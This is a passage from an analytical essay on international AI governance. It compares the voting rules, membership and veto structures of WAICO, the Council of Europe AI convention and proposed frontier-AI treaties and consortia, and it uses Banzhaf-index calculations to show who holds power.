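By November WAICO had 38 founding members. The first 37 include no G7 or EU members, and they do not include South Korea, Singapore or India. India's absence counts against the suggestion, which Magliveras mentions, that WAICO is an offshoot of the BRICS group of emerging economies.

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 cover nearly half the world's territory and population. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, which is closer to two fifths of the world's population, and China accounts for 1.4 billion of that.

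The main attraction for small states is practical help. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if all of them went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get only 27 a year. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China presents itself as speaking up for developing countries "left behind in the AI race".

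Being left out of the Western initiatives does not seem to have been enough to make a state join WAICO. Five of WAICO's 38 members (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa) had endorsed the G20 AI principles, one of the seven initiatives in the UN count, so at most 33 can come from the 118 excluded states. At least 85 of the excluded states have therefore not joined. Some may be waiting to see what WAICO does.

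Members of WAICO, China's organisation, also don't vote as a bloc. Zambia, which signed in July, abstained on Russia's draft in November. At least 42 of the 79 votes for that draft came from states outside WAICO, so more states supported Russia's position than belong to WAICO.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first founding member to approve the agreement. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, in a statement published by the state news agency Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said that WAICO would focus on cooperation and capacity building for the Global South and invited more countries to join. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti. After that,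 WAICO needed at most one more ratification to come into existence.

The low threshold gives small states a reason to ratify early, because the first members will write the Council's rules of procedure, set the scale of contributions and approve later applicants. But if the only first members are China, Russia and one other state, China and Russia can outvote that state. The International Atomic Energy Agency needed 18 ratifications to start, so more governments had a part in its first decisions.

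### The Council of Europe's convention

Western governments had already negotiated an AI treaty through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits its parties to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to draft it. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

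The convention protects each party's consent much more carefully than WAICO's agreement does. A conference of the parties will adopt its rules of procedure by consensus and can make recommendations. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Every party must also consent before a country that did not help draft the convention can join.

The convention also has something close to an opt-out. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but can choose whether to apply it directly to private companies or deal with the risks they create in other ways. The United States was among the countries that pressed for this flexibility. Governments can also exempt activities that protect national security.

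These protections have not led states to ratify the convention. Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members.

| | UN panel and Dialogue | WAICO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Every UN member | Any state the Council approves | Council of Europe members, the EU and other drafters, and later any state all parties accept |
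| Can a majority outvote a member? | Yes, in the General Assembly | Yes, by two thirds | Not on amendments or new members |
| Ratifications needed | None | Three | Five |
| United States | Voted against the panel's members | Not a member | Signed but has not ratified |
| China | Supports both | Founder and host | Not a signatory |

WAICO's faster start probably has more to do with what each treaty requires of its members. Joining WAICO mainly gives a government access to meetings and projects, while ratifying the convention commits it to duties that may require its public authorities to change how they use AI. Many governments also need parliamentary approval to ratify.

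### Did the voting rules affect who joined?

The United States signed a convention that no majority can change without its consent, and later, under a new president, opposed a panel that a majority appoints. The change in government explains these decisions better than a great power's desire for a veto. The new administration has not tried to ratify the convention, and in February 2025 it also refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which bound nobody and involved no vote.

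AI bodies vary too little to compare how small states respond to different voting rules. Every AI body so far gives each state an equal voice, and no one has offered a small state a place in one with weighted votes or a great-power veto. None of these bodies has yet imposed a decision that a member badly wanted to avoid, so their voting rules have not been tested under serious disagreement. The League of Nations had been running for more than a decade before Japan's invasion of Manchuria tested its voting rule.

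A state that joins one side's body can still join the other's. Georgia, for example, signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. As long as neither side demands loyalty, a small state can benefit from both and use one as its outside option when bargaining with the other. This would become harder if the two sides adopted incompatible technical standards, and SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

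### What other governments asked for in September 2026

In September 2026 Singapore called for a framework convention on AI. In this kind of treaty, governments first agree on general aims and how they will meet, then add detailed commitments in later protocols, which each state can join or refuse. The first step is easy for governments to accept because it commits them to little. Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer this way, with a convention in 1985 and binding limits two years later.

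A framework convention can also postpone the argument over voting indefinitely. The parties to the 1992 UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they still decide by consensus, and a few oil exporters have often been able to weaken the result. Singapore's idea would at least start the treaty discussion that Magliveras found missing at the UN. But the states that want strong AI rules would need to settle the voting rule at the start, while other states still want them to sign.

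Finland and Norway led a joint declaration the same month. Governments can issue a declaration quickly because it needs no ratification or voting rule, but they can drop it just as quickly.

Pakistan, one of WAICO's founders, warned about gatekeeping, presumably meaning that the few countries with frontier AI will decide who else may use it and on what terms. A vote in an international body protects a state against this only if the body controls access to the technology, and no existing body does. American and Chinese companies can refuse to sell to a country, or their governments can forbid them to, whatever the General Assembly recommends.

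### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China took opposing positions at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that the United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI. At the time, the two countries were preparing for their first official talks on AI under President Trump.

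After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The "super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The channel could matter a good deal if an AI system caused damage that one government mistook for an attack by the other. Other countries would benefit too, though they have no right to the information shared through it.

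Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. In bilateral talks, each country has a veto and neither can be outvoted by smaller states. This makes it easier for them to start talks, but not more willing to commit.

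US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that agreement in their published accounts.

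## Voting rules in proposals for a frontier AI body, 2023 to 2026

No existing AI body can stop a company from training a model. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several that could, but most proposals don't specify how members would vote. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions of all kinds and left the choice between consensus and simple majority for later research.

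Two later proposals are detailed enough to show who could block what. One is a treaty to prevent superintelligence, under the joint control of the United States and China. The other is a joint project to build advanced AI, in which the United States would have just over half the votes. Both limit training by the amount of computation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps chips perform.

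### A council of the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this research could take decades, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. The institute, an American group, considers the race towards superintelligence an unacceptable risk of human extinction.

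An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a new policy, a budget or an appointment. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips, monitor data centres and set detailed limits. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

| Decision | Who decides |
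|---|---|
| Training above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exemption and neither power vetoes it |
| Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Training below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Any party can ask, but both powers must agree |
| Finding that a party broke the agreement | Both powers must agree |
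| Selling chip-making equipment, even to another party | Both powers must agree |
| Amending the agreement | Both powers must agree, and no other party votes |
| Admitting new parties | No procedure |

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under these strict limits, owners could keep running those models but could retrain them only a little.

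Routine inspections would need no vote. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre under constant monitoring. The Council would vote on whether to inspect suspected secret sites. The country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory.

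Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under that convention, a single member can demand an inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese spies and satellites, and on a rule that the technical body must share everything it learns with both countries. If China blocked an inspection, the United States would at least know it had reason for concern. Other parties would have no comparable right to the information.

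Under the draft, either the United States or China can refuse permission for a training run before it starts. If the model then shows worrying abilities, the technical body can order a pause, but either power could veto the order. Read literally, the draft lets China prevent an American run from starting but doesn't let it stop one it has already approved, because the United States could veto the pause.

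Small states would get no vote on the Council. They could ask for inspections, suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the technical body's research division. The Council could also invite some of them to its debates. Small states would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which Council members would fund, and they could keep using AI chips under supervision.

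Leaving would give small states little protection. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it left, and it would still face the agreement's enforcement afterward. In the International Monetary Fund, by contrast, small states' freedom to leave was meant to restrain the larger voters.

As a last resort, any party could enforce the agreement by sabotaging or bombing facilities if it had credible evidence that they were being used to build superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so a great power could block any finding against its own attack. A small state with data centres would have good reason to make a vote on such attacks its first demand.

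### An Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought wants a group of democracies to build advanced AI together. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argued that Intelsat, a satellite consortium, showed that countries can jointly build a strategically important technology. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turned the idea into a rough draft treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

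The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP without the project's approval. Each member's voting power would depend on its ownership share.

| Owner | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
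| Countries "in good standing", whether or not they join | 10% |
| Other governments and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought's summary and its draft treaty differ on the threshold for major decisions, such as the AI's basic values, when to release a model and how to amend the treaty. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), while the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

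The founders' condition matters a great deal. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes, and the project would sell the 23% in stages. Until other governments bought some of it, the voting shares would total at most 77 points, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%. Without that condition, the United States could then take every major decision alone, unless unsold shares counted towards the total. With it, the United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block it. Nobody could pass anything over American opposition under either version.

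The United States might also be able to license training outside the project. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include approving outside training runs, so the American majority would be enough to approve runs by American companies. Members would accept oversight of their training, and enforcing the agreement is a major decision, but the draft has no procedure for opening an inspection.

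The partners' best protection is physical control over the computing. Half of it would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If New Zealand could use its switch alone, it would have a stronger veto than any voting rule is likely to give it. The project would also encrypt its models, if technically possible, so that nobody could use them without the agreement of six founders.

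By default, any government willing to pay and follow the rules could buy shares, including China's, and excluding one would be a major decision. Small states that didn't buy any would still receive money if they stayed in good standing, mainly by not training very large models themselves and not attacking members. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally and the other half by population. If about 180 countries shared the equal half, each would own 0.028% of the project and receive about $280 million on a yearly profit of $1 trillion, a large sum for a country of a million people. But only governments with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so these shares would give small states no say.

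The arrangement would end five years after the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, and members would then agree on permanent terms. When Intelsat's members negotiated their permanent terms, European governments won better ones, partly because the system still needed their ground stations. But an American government that already had AGI might not need anything from its partners.

### Proposals that borrow from existing bodies

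In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such an agency the following month, but neither he nor the OpenAI group proposed a voting rule.

If governments copied the IAEA's rules for an AI body, inspections would depend on an agreement with each country, a board majority could declare a breach, and amendments would need the approval of two thirds of the members. The board and the general conference would both have to approve new members. Small states would get technical help and a chance at elected board seats. The new agency could not stop a training run, because the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor. Unless governments left out the exemption that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives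 to nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China would escape inspection.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license training and stop dangerous runs, and the body would check that they did so. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A small state with a good regulator could then sell its AI products abroad without convincing each importing country separately.

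As with ICAO's audits, other governments would put pressure on a country through control of their own markets. The hardest vote would be on whether to withdraw certification from the United States or China. The rules might let a majority do this, but every member would then have to give up most of the AI it used. ICAO's opt-out would cause a different problem, because a single exemption could make a limit on dangerous training fail, whereas one country's exemption from a rule on voice recorders does little harm to the others.

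Other proposals would give an international laboratory a monopoly on the most advanced work. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called for a worldwide cap on computing power and a Multinational AGI Consortium under "democratic oversight". That phrase could mean arrangements as different as one vote per state, votes weighted by population, or control by a few elected governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that the consortium would handle all training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The most important votes would then be about what the laboratory built and who could use it.

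Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if its risks were unacceptable. They name seven places that had such institutes or something similar: Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Most small states would therefore have no part in a decision to pause unless they set up an institute or the network gave them a vote.

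The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, aims to spread AI's benefits and reduce its risks through decisions that people everywhere can accept as legitimate. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would move projects into a joint laboratory once their risk passed a "tolerable" level and forbid those whose risk was "unacceptable". Neither term has a fixed meaning, so whoever applies them has the power to stop a project. Governments can leave such questions to later protocols in a framework convention like the one Singapore wants. A country that builds frontier AI could then join the convention but reject the protocol that gave others this power.

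Middle powers could also start without the United States and China. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a coalition before bargaining with the United States. The coalition could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to start its own programme, an "Airbus for AGI".

Such a coalition could choose any voting rule, but its strongest threats would depend on particular members. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a majority voted to stop exporting these machines and the Dutch government refused, the exports would continue, so the Netherlands would have a veto on this question under any voting rule. A vote among middle powers also could not force an inspection or stop a training run in a country outside the coalition.

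### Whom a veto protects

An American or Chinese veto preserves the default, so its effect depends on what happens when the body does nothing. If companies may train any model until the body stops them, a veto protects developers, because one friendly government can block action against a project that everyone else considers dangerous. A veto helps opponents of training if large models require a licence, because one government can block the licence.

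Disagreements about evidence are partly disagreements about whether developers may proceed by default. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they go ahead. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to convince them. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the developer has to stop under Miotti and Wasil's approach but can continue under Righetti's assumption.

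A licensing system can still contain defaults that favour developers. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods have cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. A fixed limit on training computation would therefore allow more capable models every year. After three years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be equivalent to one of $27 \times 10^{24}$ today. To offset this, the body would have to keep lowering the limit, and a veto on lowering it would protect developers.

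Small clusters would become a problem for the same reason. Under the draft, nobody has to declare a group of 16 H100s, which would take about two years to perform $10^{24}$ FLOP. After three more years of progress in training methods, the same group could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by banning research into better training methods. They also let the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the looser limit would return after 30 days unless both great powers approved the change.

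The draft also mostly leaves people free to run existing models, because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is no longer a safe assumption, because AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. A treaty signed now would probably need to restrict some uses of existing models as well. Those uses would presumably be legal until the body acted, so vetoing a restriction would protect the companies.

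Banning training until the body grants a licence would be harder for great powers to accept than their having a veto suggests, because the United States and China could each use the veto to stop the other's most valuable research. The country that is ahead loses more from a freeze, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead.

### The arithmetic of a 15-seat council

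Suppose a larger council has 15 members, including the United States and China, and needs ten votes for a decision. If no member has a veto, each has one fifteenth (6.7%) of the power on the Banzhaf index, which measures a member's share of all the cases in which some member's vote is essential.

Now suppose that the United States and China each have a veto. A proposal passes only if both support it along with at least eight of the other 13 members. The number of groups that can pass a proposal is

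$$\binom{13}{8}+\binom{13}{9}+\cdots+\binom{13}{13} = 1287+715+286+78+13+1 = 2380$$

Each great power is essential to all 2,380 winning groups. Any other member is essential only when the group contains exactly eight of the 13, and each belongs to 792 such groups. Members are therefore essential in a total of $2 \times 2380 + 13 \times 792 = 15{,}056$ cases. Each great power accounts for 15.8% of these, and each other member for 5.3%.

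The fall from 6.7% to 5.3% understates what the 13 lose, because the shares always add up to 100%, even if the council can do much less than before. In this model, vetoes reduce the other members' influence much more than they increase the holders' own. If every member voted by tossing a coin, the vote of one of the 13 would decide the outcome 12.2% of the time without vetoes and 4.8% of the time with them, while a great power's chance would rise only from 12.2% to 14.5%.

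A council could use a different rule for inspections, under which any six votes open one and nobody has a veto.

| Rule | Each great power's share | Each other member's share | Proposals that pass by coin toss | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes, no vetoes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15% | Any six members |
| Ten votes, two vetoes | 15.8% | 5.3% | 7% | Either great power, or any six members |
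| Six votes, no vetoes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 85% | Any ten members |

The Banzhaf index is the same for the six-vote rule and the ten-vote rule without vetoes, although the two rules have almost opposite effects. The index measures how members share power but not how easily the council acts. Under the six-vote rule, six small states could open an inspection in the United States even if the other nine members objected. The United States could open one in China with the support of five others.

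The effect of a voting rule also depends on the default. With votes decided by coin toss, ten votes required and two vetoes, the council would stop only 7% of training runs if companies could train until it acted, but would allow only 7% if they needed a licence first. Real governments don't vote at random, but the same voting rule could still produce either a very permissive system or a very strict one.

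Great powers could reasonably object to the six-vote rule, because inspections could expose military or commercial secrets and six hostile governments could demand them repeatedly. A limit on inspections would help, such as the 20 a year per country in Scher and colleagues' draft. Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention also suggests that harassment isn't inevitable. Any member can demand an inspection under that convention, but none did in its first 25 years. Governments may have been too cautious to use the right even when they had good reason, which would be a problem for AI too.

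Because six votes would also be worth buying, the United States and China would each have reason to offer the other 13 members aid or computing in return for support, as permanent members of the UN Security Council have done with elected members. These offers could be worth more to a small state than anything it gained from the inspections.

### Benefits, trade limits and broken promises

Both detailed proposals reward cooperation and penalize refusal. International bodies often offer such rewards. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons helps its members with peaceful chemistry, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology.

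Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only member countries could normally buy AI chips. The technical body would also have to authorise any sale to non-members of other chips made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. These include the main chips in most phones and laptops, so staying out could hurt even a country with no interest in building AI. Non-members could still rent AI chips over the internet from data centres in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop this too.

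Under Forethought's proposal, countries that cooperated without joining would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that did not cooperate would lose all AI-related trade. Some states might therefore accept the arrangement and still be worse off than if it had never been created, as may have happened with the World Trade Organization.

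The main objection to benefit sharing is that the countries that own the AI could stop sharing it later. A country keeps training or a medical machine from the IAEA even if relations break down, but a company can cut off access to an AI model in seconds. The owners would also become more tempted to stop sharing if AI made them less dependent on other countries' workers, markets and goodwill.

Voting rules can give countries a little protection against losing access. A treaty could say that every country keeps its access by default unless two thirds of the members vote to remove it. Forethought makes a country's good standing a major decision but doesn't say what the country's status is before the vote. Whatever the voting rule, if the servers were in the United States, the American government could order a company to cut a country off without asking anyone. Data centres on the recipients'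 own territory would protect them better, though these countries would still need spare parts and new models.

### Two powers or many members

The best argument for giving control to two powers is speed. Some researchers want to revise the limits on training every couple of months, and Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt fastest if few countries have to approve changes. But two governments can act quickly only when both want to. Wasil and colleagues describe how New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, relied on a joint commission that decided by consensus. By January 2023, the commission had not met since October 2021, and Russia had stopped inspections. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February, and the commission had no third member to mediate or continue the work.

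A larger council could keep meeting if the United States or China stayed away. Supporters of a two-power body can fairly reply that the council's decisions would achieve little without the absent country. For example, the IAEA's Board could condemn North Korea by large majorities but could not make it disarm.

The United States and China also have most of the relevant computing power, but they depend on others to make the chips. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory those processors need. Yet Taiwan would have no seat on Scher and colleagues' Council, and Forethought leaves it out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its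 nuclear sites. That might work, but Taiwan would have to accept limits on its most important industry from a body in which China had a veto.

The Council could add other chip-making countries as members, but because it decides by consensus, each new member would have a veto. If every member decided its vote by coin toss, a council of two would approve a quarter of all proposals and a council of five only about 3%. The two great powers could avoid this by adding members without vetoes, though those countries might then have little reason to join.

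Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow once the United States and China agree, and think sanctions could persuade some of the rest. They estimate that the two could hold back superintelligence for perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. An agreement could therefore begin with just the two of them, but it would soon need other countries' help.

Foreign intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, but Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Local authorities would therefore have to help actively, by checking sales records, questioning technicians and investigating smuggling in every country where a company might put a data centre. A government that had joined only because of sanctions could do this work badly without openly breaking any rule. A vote would give it more reason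 to make an effort, although money might work just as well.

Forethought calls its own list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but argues that the realistic alternative is for one country to make all the decisions. That is a good reason for Canada or Japan to join, since they would gain some influence, but it is much less convincing for Kenya or Brazil, which would have almost none either way.

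Countries with little influence could turn to a rival body. China already has one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose members include Kenya and Brazil. If China joined the United States in limiting AI, that organisation could help bring its members into the agreement. If China stayed outside a project like Forethought's, it could offer its own models to every country the project cut off, and the threat to end AI trade would be much weaker.
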